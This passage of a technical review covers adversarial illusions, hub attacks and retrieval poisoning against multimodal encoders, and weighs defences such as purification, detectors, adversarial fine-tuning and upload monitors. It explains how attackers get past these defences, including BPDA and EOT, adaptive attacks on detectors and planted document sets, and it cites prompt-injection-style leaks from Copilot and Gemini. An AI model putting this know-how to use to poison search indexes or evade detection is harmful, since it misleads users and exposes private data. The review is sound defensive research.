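Zhang and colleagues tried six alterations, including compression, blurring, mirroring and colour changes. The table gives the average similarity between each image's embedding and the embeddings of its altered copies.

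| Image | ImageBind | AudioCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary illusion | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| JPEG-resistant illusion | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Ordinary illusions are easy to detect, but JPEG-resistant ones are much harder, even though the attacker prepared them only for compression. On ImageBind, the similarity between an illusion and its mirror image was 0.40 for ordinary illusions and 0.87 for JPEG-resistant ones, close to the 0.97 for unaltered pictures. Preparing the illusions for compression evidently helped them withstand other alterations too.

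The spread of the scores gives a rough estimate of how often a filter would make mistakes. If the scores followed a bell curve, a threshold that made the two error rates equal on ImageBind would wrongly flag about a quarter of unaltered pictures and miss about a quarter of the resistant illusions. On AudioCLIP, both rates would be about a tenth. An attacker who optimised against all six alterations would probably evade the filter more often.

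GapAttack's images looked only slightly more natural in this test than those from the alignment-only attack. At an alignment of 0.7, Sawai and Zhou measured an average similarity of 0.38 for GapAttack and 0.32 for the alignment-only attack, compared with 0.91 for unaltered images. A filter designed for ordinary illusions should catch either attack.

### Rebuilding the picture and taking a vote

Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, proposed a defence that rebuilds the picture instead of compressing it. Their main version uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a model that reduces a picture to a compact code and reconstructs it from that code. The reconstruction tends to keep what ordinary pictures have in common and lose unusual noise. The defence works in three steps:

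1. The VAE rebuilds the picture ten times, with a little random variation in the code each time.
2. The encoder and the application process each copy separately.
3. The system returns the answer that occurs most often.

The team tested the defence on illusions against ImageBind. BindDiffusion generated a picture from each embedding, and a classifier labelled the result. The team also tried replacing the VAE with a diffusion model, which removes noise from a picture in stages.

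| Treatment | Attacker's label, attacked images | Correct label, attacked images | Correct label, unattacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 42% |
| JPEG | 0% | 25% | 37% |
| Random shifts and rotations | 0% | 32% | 36% |
| VAE, one copy | 0% | 22% | 43% |
| VAE, ten copies and a vote | 0% | 43% | 46% |
| Diffusion model, one copy | 0% | 25% | 39% |
| Diffusion model, ten copies and a vote | 0% | 34% | 45% |

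The defence restored accuracy to about the level the unprotected system reaches when it isn't under attack. JPEG compression alone also reduced the attacker's success to zero, but the new method recovered the correct answer more often. Most of that improvement came from voting, and a single VAE copy did worse than shifting and rotating the picture. Akbarian and colleagues report votes only for the generative models, so we can't tell whether voting over ten randomly shifted copies would have done as well without a VAE.

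The VAE reportedly adds less than 2% to the pipeline's computing time, taking 0.3 seconds while everything else takes about 18 seconds. But the encoder and the application also have to process ten copies instead of one, which could make the system nearly ten times slower unless it can run the copies in parallel.

### Whether voting suits every application

Akbarian and colleagues call the defence task-agnostic, meaning that it should suit any application. The term fits the rebuilding step, which returns an ordinary picture. Voting suits fewer applications because it requires answers that can match exactly. A classifier can easily label seven of ten copies "dog", but a captioner may describe the same dog in ten different sentences.

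Even in the image generation test, the vote was on a classifier's labels for the generated pictures, so someone who asked for a picture would still need a way to choose one of the ten.

The team's text generation test measured how similar the generated descriptions were to the correct label and to the attacker's label, rather than taking a vote. The descriptions stayed far from the attacker's label, but generating more copies of the picture made no significant difference. For captions, the evidence supports rebuilding the picture but gives little reason to rebuild it ten times.

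A search service could vote on the top result, but it normally stores one vector per item, so it could instead average the embeddings of the ten copies or keep the embedding most similar to the others. A captioner could likewise keep the sentence most similar to the others. These extensions are plausible, but the paper's results don't cover them.

### Why a failed attack doesn't prove that a defence works

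Akbarian and colleagues also considered an attacker who has the VAE and optimises the image through it. They counted an attack as successful once its alignment with the target reached 0.8. Attacks generally reached that level in fewer than 1,000 steps without the defence, but none did within 3,000 steps when it was in place, and most stayed below an alignment of 0.19.

The threshold was strict, since attacks on the unprotected generator succeeded at an average alignment of 0.52. But a strict threshold can't explain failures with an alignment below 0.19. The more serious problem is the team's explanation that the VAE "disrupts the gradient flow".

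*Keep It Real* (2025) notes that "simply making gradients difficult to compute does not equate to genuine robustness." If a defence makes the gradient tiny, random or misleading, the attacker's search stalls, but an image that would defeat the defence may still exist. For example, the rounding in JPEG compression also blocks the gradient, yet a smooth approximation of the rounding was enough to find illusions that survive compression.

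Attackers have standard ways to get around a blocked gradient. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence on the picture but substitutes a simpler function when calculating the gradient. For a VAE, that function could return its input unchanged, because the rebuilt picture looks much like the original. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many runs of a randomised defence to find changes that work despite the randomness.

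A stronger test of the consensus defence would combine BPDA and EOT, attack all ten copies together and count a success whenever the attacker's answer won the vote. It should also include attacks that use only queries, because those don't need gradients. Akbarian and colleagues don't report using BPDA or EOT, and nobody appears to have published such a test of their defence since.

A simpler check would be to remove the perturbation bound. An attacker who can change every pixel without limit could turn the picture into a photograph of the target, which the VAE should reproduce. If the optimisation still failed, the optimisation itself would be at fault, and the original failures would be weak evidence that the defence works.

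Stronger attacks made a large difference in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tested AI agents on attacked web-shop pages. With JPEG compression as the defence, the agent's accuracy was 40% (24 of 60 pages) when the attacker didn't know about the defence. It fell to 8.3% (five pages) when the attacker knew about it and used BPDA. With random noise added to the page instead, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%.

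### Cleaning the embedding itself

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) cleans a picture's embedding rather than the picture itself. The simpler of its two versions embeds a phrase with no subject, "a photo of a", and moves the picture's embedding towards it in several steps, on the assumption that ordinary pictures match this phrase better than attacked ones do. The classifier then compares the cleaned embedding with the labels as usual. The other version uses a generative model of CLIP embeddings to estimate what an ordinary one looks like.

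The simpler version of CLIPure takes only 1.14 times as long as CLIP alone, because it doesn't rebuild a picture. An earlier defence based on a diffusion model took more than 6,000 times as long. CLIPure also appeared to work very well. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, CLIP's accuracy fell from 95.2% to zero under attack. With CLIPure, accuracy under attack was 91.1% for the simpler version and 88.0% for the other.

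Those figures are only as reliable as the attack used to measure them. CLIPure uses gradients to clean the embedding, so an attacker has to calculate how those gradients would change if the pixels changed. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) found in *TARO* that defences that clean by optimisation can look far more robust than they are when the attacks used to test them skip this calculation.

The geometry of the simpler version also suggests that it should have trouble with a strong illusion. If z is the image's embedding and b is the phrase's, each step rescales z and adds some of b. The cleaned embedding is therefore

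z′ = a z + c b

where a and c are numbers that depend on z only through its length and its similarity to b. For two labels with embeddings t₁ and t₂, the difference between their scores becomes

z′ · (t₁ − t₂) = a z · (t₁ − t₂) + c b · (t₁ − t₂)

The last term favours whichever label is more similar to the phrase and contains nothing else about the picture. CLIPure gave the right label to 95.6% of unattacked CIFAR-10 pictures, so this term must rarely overturn a correct label's lead. Those leads are usually small. A strong illusion gives the attacker's label a much larger lead, which the term is even less likely to overturn.

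### Adding noise until the embedding settles

Diffusion models can also clean a picture by adding random noise, which masks the attacker's changes, and then removing the noise. Wesego and Rooshenas explain that too little noise can leave the attack in place, while too much can destroy details that identify the subject.

*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffCAP, which sets the amount of noise separately for each picture. It adds noise in small steps and embeds the result each time. When two successive embeddings are similar enough, it stops adding noise and passes the picture to a diffusion model for cleaning. The developer sets the similarity threshold using pairs of clean and attacked pictures. Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP on captioning, visual question answering and classification, and report that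 it clearly outperformed earlier defences on the tasks that generate text.

They also prove that enough noise will restore the original label under certain assumptions. Let p₁ be the chance that CLIP gives a noisy version of the original picture its right label, and p₂ the chance of the next most likely label. The standard deviation σ of the noise, measured relative to the picture, must be at least

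σ = 2‖δ‖ / (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here ‖δ‖ is the overall size of the attacker's change, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

This guarantee is too weak to cover the illusions described earlier. If an attacker changes each of the roughly 150,000 values in a picture by 16/255, ‖δ‖ is about 24 on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. Even if CLIP gave the right label a probability of 99%, σ would have to be about 10, or ten times the brightness range. No encoder could recognise a picture under that much noise. For changes of only 1/255, σ would still have to be about 0.65. DiffCAP may work in practice with much less noise, but only experiments can show that.

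*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* casts doubt on DiffCAP's main idea, which is to adjust the amount of noise to each input. On the web-shop pages it tested, the overall level of noise provided the protection, and estimating the level from each input added none. An attacker might also create an illusion whose embedding hardly moves when the first noise is added. DiffCAP could then stop before it had removed the attack. JPEG-resistant illusions show that attackers can make embeddings more stable.

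Cleaning with a diffusion model can still help against an informed attacker. Wesego and Rooshenas's own method, TARO, combines versions of the picture cleaned at several noise levels. When they attacked the whole process with complete gradients, TARO improved accuracy over earlier diffusion defences. Their experiments concern classification and don't show how well TARO would restore an embedding that several applications share.

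### Asking CLIP whether a picture looks tampered with

The A4D detector tries to recognise attacked pictures without cleaning them. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks on ordinary image classifiers also shift a picture's CLIP embedding in a fairly predictable way. A4D scores the embedding against ten phrases, such as "An image with corrupted pixels". It uses 200 clean pictures to learn how these scores normally vary, and combines the ten into a single score. The check takes about 0.009 seconds per picture.

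The team measured how often a random attacked picture scored higher than a random clean one, where guessing would give 50%. For projected gradient descent, the method used to make illusions, the rate was 95% to 99.7%, depending on the classifier under attack. For two other attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, it was only 63% to 86%. The changes those attacks make follow the edges of objects and look less like noise.

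Results depend on the exact wording. "An image with noise" worked well, while "A noisy image" barely separated attacked pictures from clean ones. Krakover and colleagues chose the phrases by hand, based on how they performed on test pictures, and acknowledge that the same phrases may not work for every attack.

A4D's high detection scores against projected gradient descent can't be assumed to hold for illusions. The attacks in these tests were aimed at other classifiers and shifted CLIP's embedding as a side effect. Someone who makes an illusion for CLIP controls the same embedding that A4D examines, and could add a term to the optimisation that keeps the ten scores normal while the embedding moves towards the target. The main experiments don't include an attacker who knows about the detector.

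### What cleaning costs a search service

A search service has to clean every picture it stores, including the harmless ones. In the hub experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that alterations such as compression, blurring and mirroring reduced correct first results by an average of 14.1%. On ImageBind, the share of searches with a correct first result would fall from 48.4% to about 42% if that figure is relative, or to about 34% if it means percentage points.

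The team then included the same alterations when preparing hubs. The adapted hubs still came first in 24.6% of searches, down from 85.1% for ordinary hubs without a defence. That is about 6,150 of 25,000 searches, or 60 times as many as the strongest natural hub reached. Cleaning would also make legitimate searches worse, even when nobody was attacking the service. A service that adopted cleaning later would have to embed its existing collection again, because the stored vectors would still come from the uncleaned files.

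A consistency check would do less damage to search, because the service could store the embedding of the original file and use the copies only for checking. The main drawbacks are that the service would have to compute extra embeddings for each upload and would wrongly flag some harmless files.

### Applying these defences to sound

The defence tests described here all used images, although illusions and hubs also work with sound. Akbarian and colleagues say their method scales across modalities, but using it on recordings would require a generative model that can rebuild sound. A consistency check would be easier to adapt. A service could compare a clip's embedding with those of copies compressed as MP3s, shifted slightly in time or mixed with quiet noise.

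The thresholds for images wouldn't apply to audio, so the developer would first have to measure how much those changes move the embeddings of genuine recordings, and whether they make search worse. There is little accuracy to lose, since ImageBind usually failed to rank the right caption first even for unaltered clips. An attacker could also prepare for MP3 compression by including an approximation of it in the optimisation, much as Zhang and colleagues did for JPEG.

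## Encoders trained to resist small changes

A developer can retrain the encoder so that small changes to a file barely affect its embedding, instead of cleaning every file before embedding it. Researchers call this adversarial fine-tuning because the training uses images that an attack has altered. Like backdoor repair, it requires access to the encoder's parameters, so customers of a commercial encoder have to rely on the vendor to do it.

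### Training against the worst small change

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed a method called FARE, which later researchers have extended or used as a baseline. It uses two copies of CLIP's image encoder. The original, θ₀, stays fixed, while training adjusts the copy, θ, to minimise the average of this quantity over many images x:

L(θ, x) = max ‖θ(x + δ) − θ₀(x)‖², over all changes δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

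For each image, projected gradient descent searches for the change within the perturbation bound ε that moves the new encoder's embedding furthest from the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. Training then reduces that distance. Because the bound also allows no change, the loss keeps the embeddings of unaltered images close to their original values too.

FARE needs no labels or captions. An earlier method, TeCoA, trained CLIP to label attacked ImageNet pictures correctly. This helped on ImageNet, but when both methods were trained at 2/255, average accuracy on unaltered images from 13 other datasets fell from 73.1% to 60.0% with TeCoA and to 67.0% with FARE. TeCoA's loss also ignores the embedding's length, which some applications use.

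The training took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation that went into the original CLIP.

### Why one replacement can protect many applications

An application built on θ₀ is designed to use θ₀'s embeddings. If the new encoder produces nearly the same embeddings, even for altered images, the application can work as before. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the encoder in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which connect CLIP to two different language models, without retraining anything else.

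For applications that compare images with text, they also proved a limit on how much the scores can change. For any two image embeddings a and b, and any text embedding t,

|cos(a, t) − cos(b, t)| ≤ 2‖a − b‖ / ‖b‖

If the new encoder's embedding of an altered image stays close to the original embedding of the clean image, the image's alignment with every sentence stays nearly the same. The developer therefore doesn't have to guess which sentence an attacker will choose.

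The limit guarantees that a ranking will hold only if the embedding hardly moves. In ImageBind, the average alignment is 0.29 for a correct label and 0.09 for a random one, so an attack could produce a tie by lowering the first and raising the second by 0.10 each. The limit rules this out only while the embedding moves by less than 5% of its length. Protection against larger movements has to be shown by experiment.

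FARE doesn't change the text encoder, so a search service could keep its stored text vectors, but it would have to embed its images again.

### Accuracy with and without an attack

The table shows average accuracy on the 13 datasets and CIDEr scores for LLaVA's captions of MS-COCO photographs. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches ones that people wrote, and it can exceed 100.

| Encoder | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, 2/255 | Accuracy, 4/255 | Captions, unaltered | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 |
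|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 |

The improvement is large, but an attack at 4/255 still cuts the caption score to about a third of the original encoder's score on clean images. Training at the larger bound gives more protection but lowers accuracy more.

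Some losses were much more severe than the averages. On satellite images, accuracy without any attack fell from 62.6% to 25.4% with the encoder trained at 2/255, and to 18.3% with the one trained at 4/255. LLaVA's F1 score for judging whether an object was present in an unaltered picture fell from 84.5% to 80.8% and 76.3%, respectively. A blind person using such a model would get some protection from attacks, but also more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

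### Forcing a mistake and choosing the answer

The attacks in the table only had to make the output worse, whereas an adversarial illusion has to produce a particular result. In the closest test to an illusion, Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output one of six chosen texts, such as a false warning about vaccines, with 25 images per text. They ran the attack for 10,000 steps because it was much less successful with 500.

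The attack succeeded on all 150 attempts against the original CLIP, even at 2/255. Against FARE trained at 2/255, it never succeeded at that bound and succeeded three times at 4/255. It never succeeded against the encoder trained at 4/255. However, the test counted only outputs that contained the exact target text, so an image that failed it could still be close enough to the target to mislead a search engine or classifier.

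The hardened encoders also stopped attacks prepared on the original CLIP. Images altered at 4/255 to mislead OpenFlamingo cut LLaVA's caption score to 25.5 with the original encoder, compared with 108.8 with FARE trained at 4/255. This would help against an attacker who prepares images on public CLIP models. But Schlarmann and colleagues released their hardened encoders too, and an attacker who prepares images on the encoder the target system uses can do the damage shown in the table.

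Most of the illusion experiments allowed changes of up to 16/255, four times the largest bound in these targeted tests. The only evidence at that level comes from a different attack, which altered images to make LLaVA answer harmful requests. With unaltered images, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 requests using the original encoder and 13 using FARE. Those counts rose to 24 and 15 at 16/255, and to 36 and 23 at 64/255. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness.

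### Limiting the drift of clean embeddings

FARE can become unstable early in training, particularly at large perturbation bounds, and lose much of what CLIP had learned. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, keep FARE's loss but add an explicit limit on how far the embedding of an unaltered image may move:

‖θ(x) − θ₀(x)‖² ≤ ρ ‖θ₀(x)‖²

The developer chooses ρ. A small extra network sets the penalty for each image and raises it when the embedding drifts past the limit. A fixed penalty for every image gave a worse balance between accuracy and robustness.

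The results below are again averages over 13 datasets, but for a smaller version of CLIP than the one in the previous table.

| Encoder | Unaltered | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 54.1% | 39.4% | 26.7% | 9.4% |
| LORE, trained at 2/255 | 57.0% | 42.5% | 29.6% | 10.8% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 44.7% | 37.2% | 30.1% | 18.2% |
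| LORE, trained at 4/255 | 50.2% | 42.2% | 35.0% | 22.5% |

LORE did better than FARE on both clean and attacked images, so some of FARE's loss of clean accuracy came from how it was trained and wasn't necessary for robustness. LORE still lost almost 14 percentage points of clean accuracy when trained at 4/255.

Khodabandeh and colleagues also show that the limit keeps an image's alignment with any text within 2√ρ of its original value. At ρ = 0.1, a setting they used, the alignment can still change by 0.63, more than twice the average alignment of a correct pair in ImageBind, so the measured accuracy is better evidence than this guarantee.

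They also applied the method to DINOv2, an image encoder that doesn't use text, and trained it at 8/255. Its ImageNet accuracy was 80.5% on unaltered images and 21.8% on images attacked at 8/255, compared with 69.4% and 16.0% for FARE.

### Corrections after the encoder

Two other proposals leave the encoder unchanged and adjust its output. One is COLA, a classification method from *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). It makes four altered copies of the picture by cropping, flipping or resizing it, and has a language model write descriptions of each class. It then keeps only the part of each picture embedding that lies along the 256 directions that best summarise the descriptions' embeddings. The picture gets the label whose descriptions most closely match the original and its four copies overall.

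On ImageNet pictures attacked at 1/255, COLA raised CLIP's accuracy from 1.1% to 50.0%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Across nine other datasets, accuracy under attack with COLA was 46% at 1/255 and about 25% at 4/255. Classifying the ImageNet pictures took 28 minutes with COLA, compared with 10 for CLIP alone.

The paper presents the reduction to text directions as a way to filter out the attack, but the geometry suggests it does little. If the label embeddings lie entirely within those directions, as the paper's proof assumes, the reduction multiplies the picture's similarity to every label by the same number, so it can't change which label ranks first for a single embedding. It added roughly three percentage points at most on ImageNet and its variants, so most of the benefit probably came from comparing several versions of the picture. An attacker can prepare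 for altered versions, as the JPEG-resistant illusions showed. Zhu and colleagues gave the attacker CLIP's parameters but left attacks adapted to their defence for future work.

COLA also needs a list of possible labels, so it doesn't repair the embedding that a captioner or image generator would receive. But it can be added to a hardened encoder. With a version of FARE trained on a smaller dataset, it raised ImageNet accuracy under attack from 14.0% to 37.5%.

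In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) propose moving all the text embeddings towards the average image embedding, in a direction at right angles to the differences between texts. The move changes an image's distance from each text but not which texts are closer, so accuracy on clean inputs stays the same.

Closing the gap between image and text embeddings helps when the text embeddings are slightly wrong. A small error tilts the boundary between two labels, and the tilt affects images far from the texts more than those nearby. Closing the gap made results more stable when the team added random noise or stored the vectors with less precision, and it improved accuracy when they reworded the texts.

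They didn't test adversarial attacks, but their theorem implies that the move can't stop an illusion. The move preserves the order of the texts by closeness to any image embedding, including a corrupted one, so if the attacker's label was closest before the move, it is still closest afterwards.

### Sound, video and other modalities

Image encoders have received most of the attention, but encoders for other modalities are also vulnerable. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested ImageBind, LanguageBind and a related model, UniBind, on six modalities. Changes of up to 2/255 reduced UniBind's accuracy by 95% on images, 89% on sounds and 100% on point clouds, which describe three-dimensional shapes.

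One defence keeps the encoder and adds a small network that learns to correct the embeddings of attacked inputs. It improved accuracy by up to 47.3% at a perturbation size of 4/255 while training less than 1% of the parameters. But the added network receives only the embedding, so it can't distinguish an altered picture from a genuine picture of the target if both have the same embedding. CrossFire tries to create such a match.

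*RLBind* (Lu, 2025) retrains LanguageBind's encoders in two stages. The first applies FARE separately to images, sounds, thermal images and video. The second uses labels and trains each encoder to give clean and attacked versions of an input similar scores for every class. The table shows results for encoders trained at 4/255.

| Modality and encoder | Unaltered | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
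| Images, original | 74.1% | 9.1% | 2.8% |
| Images, FARE | 76.0% | 38.1% | 21.1% |
| Images, RLBind | 77.4% | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Sounds, original | 94.8% | 19.5% | 14.3% |
| Sounds, FARE | 83.8% | 26.3% | 14.5% |
| Sounds, RLBind | 92.5% | 34.3% | 18.0% |
| Video, original | 42.7% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Video, FARE | 32.1% | 26.8% | 23.8% |
| Video, RLBind | 51.6% | 39.0% | 32.6% |

RLBind helped least with sound, improving accuracy at 4/255 by less than four percentage points. The gains on unaltered images and video may partly reflect the labelled training, which used the same datasets as the tests. On thermal images, RLBind scored exactly 85% both with and without an attack. That score probably comes from very few images, because Lu sampled only ten examples per class for the second stage.

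These tests measured whether an attack made the encoder misclassify its input. An illusion test would instead align a sound with a sentence chosen by the attacker and pass the result to several applications.

### Why no single distance fits

A model has certified robustness when a mathematical proof shows that no change within a given bound can alter its result. Tests against known attacks can't prove this. Interval bound propagation is one way to prove it for a classifier. It calculates the range of values that each part of the network could take when the input varies within the bound. If the correct label scores highest across the whole range, no attack within the bound can change the classification.

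An encoder doesn't produce a label, so the guarantee would have to take another form:

if x and x′ differ by at most r, then θ(x) and θ(x′) differ by at most γ

In the illusions paper, Zhang and colleagues raise problems with both numbers. The right γ depends on the application. A classifier that separates similar species may rely on differences smaller than the γ that suits a general captioner. A developer who knows the application can choose γ to fit it, but a shared encoder also serves applications that don't exist yet.

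They object that no pixel distance r corresponds to a difference in meaning. They show one altered picture that looks much the same although some pixels changed by more than 0.3 of their range, and another that looks different although every change was below 0.3. Brightening a whole photograph, for instance, can change every pixel a lot without changing the subject, while adding a faint object can require smaller changes. If r is too small, attackers can use larger changes that people still overlook, but if it is too large, the encoder treats images with different meanings as the same.

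This is a convincing argument that no single bound can allow every harmless change and exclude every meaningful one. It is a weaker argument against adversarial fine-tuning, because 0.3 of the range is about 77/255, far above the bounds used in training. A developer can choose a bound well below the size at which changes usually alter a picture's meaning and still block the least visible attacks. The satellite results suggest that even a small bound can hurt performance when fine detail matters, although training only on ImageNet may have contributed.

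A limit on each pixel also says nothing about attacks such as CaptionFool, which makes large changes to a few patches.

### Whether robustness ruins accuracy

Zhang and colleagues expected adversarial training to make applications significantly less accurate, because it had already reduced accuracy on simple image datasets such as CIFAR-10 and because training data that links different modalities is scarce.

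That expectation was too pessimistic for images and small bounds. FARE trained at 2/255 reduced LLaVA's caption score by 5% and average classification accuracy by about six percentage points. Training at 4/255 reduced the caption score by 11% and average accuracy by 12 points. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.2% to 77.7%, which is much closer to the expected loss. For sound, FARE at 4/255 lowered accuracy by 11 points and gave almost no protection at that bound, but RLBind's second training stage, which uses labels, recovered most of the lost accuracy.

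The expectation remains largely untested at 16/255, the usual bound for illusions. Khodabandeh and colleagues found that training CLIP with FARE at 8/255 and 10/255 substantially reduced its clean accuracy. LORE reduced that loss. Its DINOv2 result suggests that an encoder can stay accurate at 8/255, but that model was tested only on the dataset it was trained on.

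## Pipeline designs that limit the spread

An operator who can't repair the encoder can still limit the damage from a corrupted embedding. Most ways of doing this use evidence that the embedding doesn't contain, such as the original file or the uploader's identity.

### A second model that reads the original file

The most direct check is to run the original file through a separately trained model and compare its result with the application's. The second model must not receive the first encoder's embedding, or the error would carry over. Each encoder has its own vector space, so the operator has to compare labels or rankings instead of vectors.

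The illusions experiments suggest that this can work. A separate image classifier still gave most of the altered inputs their original label, and it gave none of them the label the attacker wanted.

Checking results with a second model requires the operator to run that model and keep the original files. Requiring the two models to agree exactly would cause too many false alarms. ImageBind ranked the correct label first for only 67% of unaltered ImageNet pictures, so it would disagree with even a perfect second model on about a third of them. A more tolerant rule would flag a file only if the second model ranked the first model's answer far down its list.

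The checker should compare each image with the user's question, which could show that Ju and colleagues' altered images are irrelevant. Comparing each image with its caption would miss them.

A second public encoder helps less than it seems, because an attacker can download both encoders and optimise one image against them together:

minimise Σᵢ λᵢ [1 − cos(θᵢ(x + δ), tᵢ)]

Here θᵢ is the i-th encoder, tᵢ is the target's vector in that encoder's space, and λᵢ is the encoder's weight. To make a hub this way, Zhang and colleagues embed the same sample queries with every encoder, calculate a separate centre for each and weight the encoders equally. The image's vector in each space only has to match the target in that space. Each extra encoder adds one term to the sum, while the attacker still has about 150,000 pixel values to adjust. In the illusions experiments, images optimised against two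 OpenCLIP encoders of different designs misled both every time.

A checker gives better protection if the attacker can't download or query it, and if its design and training data differ from those of the model it checks. The attacker then has to rely on an alteration made using another model to fool the checker too, which is less reliable but sometimes works. Keeping a model private gives less protection if its developers started from a public version of CLIP.

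### Reordering search results

A search service can also rerank its results with a second model, which can demote an item that ranked highly only because of its altered embedding. In Ha and colleagues' experiments, reranking caused altered fakes to be selected less often but convincing unaltered fakes to be selected more often.

A reranker can only reorder the results it receives. With one hub in the ImageBind collection, the correct photograph was still in the top ten in 79.8% of searches. A perfect reranker working on those ten results could therefore put it first in 79.8% of searches, compared with 10.9% without reranking. If an attacker planted enough hubs to fill all ten places, the reranker would not receive the correct photograph at all.

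Reranking costs more than comparing stored vectors because the second model has to process the query with every candidate.

### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose 1 upload in 100,000 is malicious, and a detector catches 99% of malicious uploads and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. These invented rates would give the following results for 10 million uploads.

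| | Malicious uploads | Innocent uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged by the detector | 99 | 99,999 |
| Flagged again by an independent second check | 98 | 1,000 |

The detector flags about 1,000 innocent uploads for each real attack it catches. At 30 seconds per flagged file, human review would take more than 800 hours. The detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.001% to flag only one innocent upload per attack.

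The last row assumes a second check with the same accuracy and independent errors, which reduces the ratio to about ten to one. The improvement will be smaller if both checks tend to flag the same unusual but harmless pictures.

An alarm is therefore a good reason to run another check or temporarily keep an item out of search results, but not to delete the file or accuse the person who uploaded it.

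### Limiting how many unrelated searches one item can answer

A universal hub depends on appearing in unrelated searches, so a service can limit that directly. Habler and colleagues' scanner groups sample queries into n topics and calculates how evenly an item's appearances are spread among them:

spread = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ / log n

Here pⱼ is the share of the item's appearances that come from topic j. The spread is 1 if the item appears equally often in every topic and 0 if it appears in only one. Universal hubs had a spread of 0.92. On one collection of food photographs, using this measure alongside a simple count of appearances found one or two more of the ten planted hubs for the same review effort.

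Instead of deleting an item that exceeds the limit, the service can move it down the results by subtracting a penalty from its similarity scores, as Habler and colleagues suggest. Some harmless items are popular everywhere, though, and the penalty would make them less visible too. Reviewing items before penalizing them takes work, since the most suspicious 0.1% of a million items is 1,000 items.

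Hubs aimed at one topic had a spread of only 0.06, so this limit would miss them. An attacker can also use several items that each answer only one query. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) planted ten text documents for each target question in a collection of 100,000. Each document repeated the question's wording and added a false claim. All ten passed the upload check from Pathak and Sharma's earlier work, because none appeared in the results for many of the sample queries. Together they took all ten places in the results for the target question, and the language model repeated the false claim for 88% of the target questions.

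Pathak and Sharma argue that no upload check based only on the documents' embeddings and a set of sample queries can reliably stop this attack. For any such check,

share of attacks caught − share of innocent uploads flagged ≤ D

where D measures how different the two kinds of upload look to the check. If D is close to zero, the check can catch more attacks only by flagging about as many more innocent uploads. The team trained a classifier on thousands of examples to see whether it could tell them apart. It caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of comparable innocent uploads.

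The inequality is proven, but the claim that D is close to zero is based on experiments. The classifier separated attacks perfectly from ordinary uploads. It failed only against sets of documents on a narrow subject, which Pathak and Sharma had placed in the same poorly covered parts of the vector space as the attacks. They didn't measure how often real users upload such sets, so an upload check might do better in practice than the 4.2% figure.

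Users' searches can reveal a planted set of documents, because it appears almost only for its target question, while a new set of genuine documents should appear for many different searches. A monitor that looked for recent items appearing almost only for one question caught every attack in a test with 300 attacks and 300 innocent uploads, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The monitor needs access to users' recent searches, which raises privacy concerns, and it can act only after someone has received the planted results. An attacker could also try to evade it by waiting until the items are no longer recent, targeting a popular question or submitting fake searches. These experiments used only text encoders, so they don't show how well the monitor would detect sets of altered images.

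### Controlling who can add items

Limiting write access can stop an attack before it reaches the index, but many services depend on outside contributions. Even a company's private collection may be open to outsiders. If a search tool indexes everything people share with an employee, anyone who can share a file with that employee can add to the index. Habler and colleagues cite two demonstrations on real products. Zenity Labs misled Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single document, and Noma Security used one shared Google Doc to make Google's Gemini search leak private emails and documents.

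Eric (2026), in *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題*, tested what happens when several companies store documents in one database. He asked about one company's refund period, which its genuine policy set at 30 days. Without an access filter, another company's 365-day policy ranked first, with a similarity of 0.80 compared with 0.72 for the genuine policy. Limiting the search to the first company's documents fixed this. But when he added an unapproved 180-day policy under the first company's name, the filter did not exclude it, and it ranked first with a similarity of 0.78.

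Eric wrote the three policies for the test, so the test shows how the failure works but not how common it is. Access filters limit which documents a user can search, but someone still has to decide which documents to trust.

A service can record each item's uploader, upload time, source and approver. If one item turns out to be malicious, the operator can then find everything else from the same account. Pathak and Sharma note that their limit on upload checks doesn't apply to such records, because the records add information that isn't in the embeddings. However, this approach requires a reliable way to identify contributors, which public forums and crawled websites usually lack, and an attacker can spread malicious items over many accounts.

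The service should also compute every embedding itself instead of accepting vectors from contributors. This takes more processing time, but it would stop the attacks that insert vectors directly.

### Checking where an encoder came from

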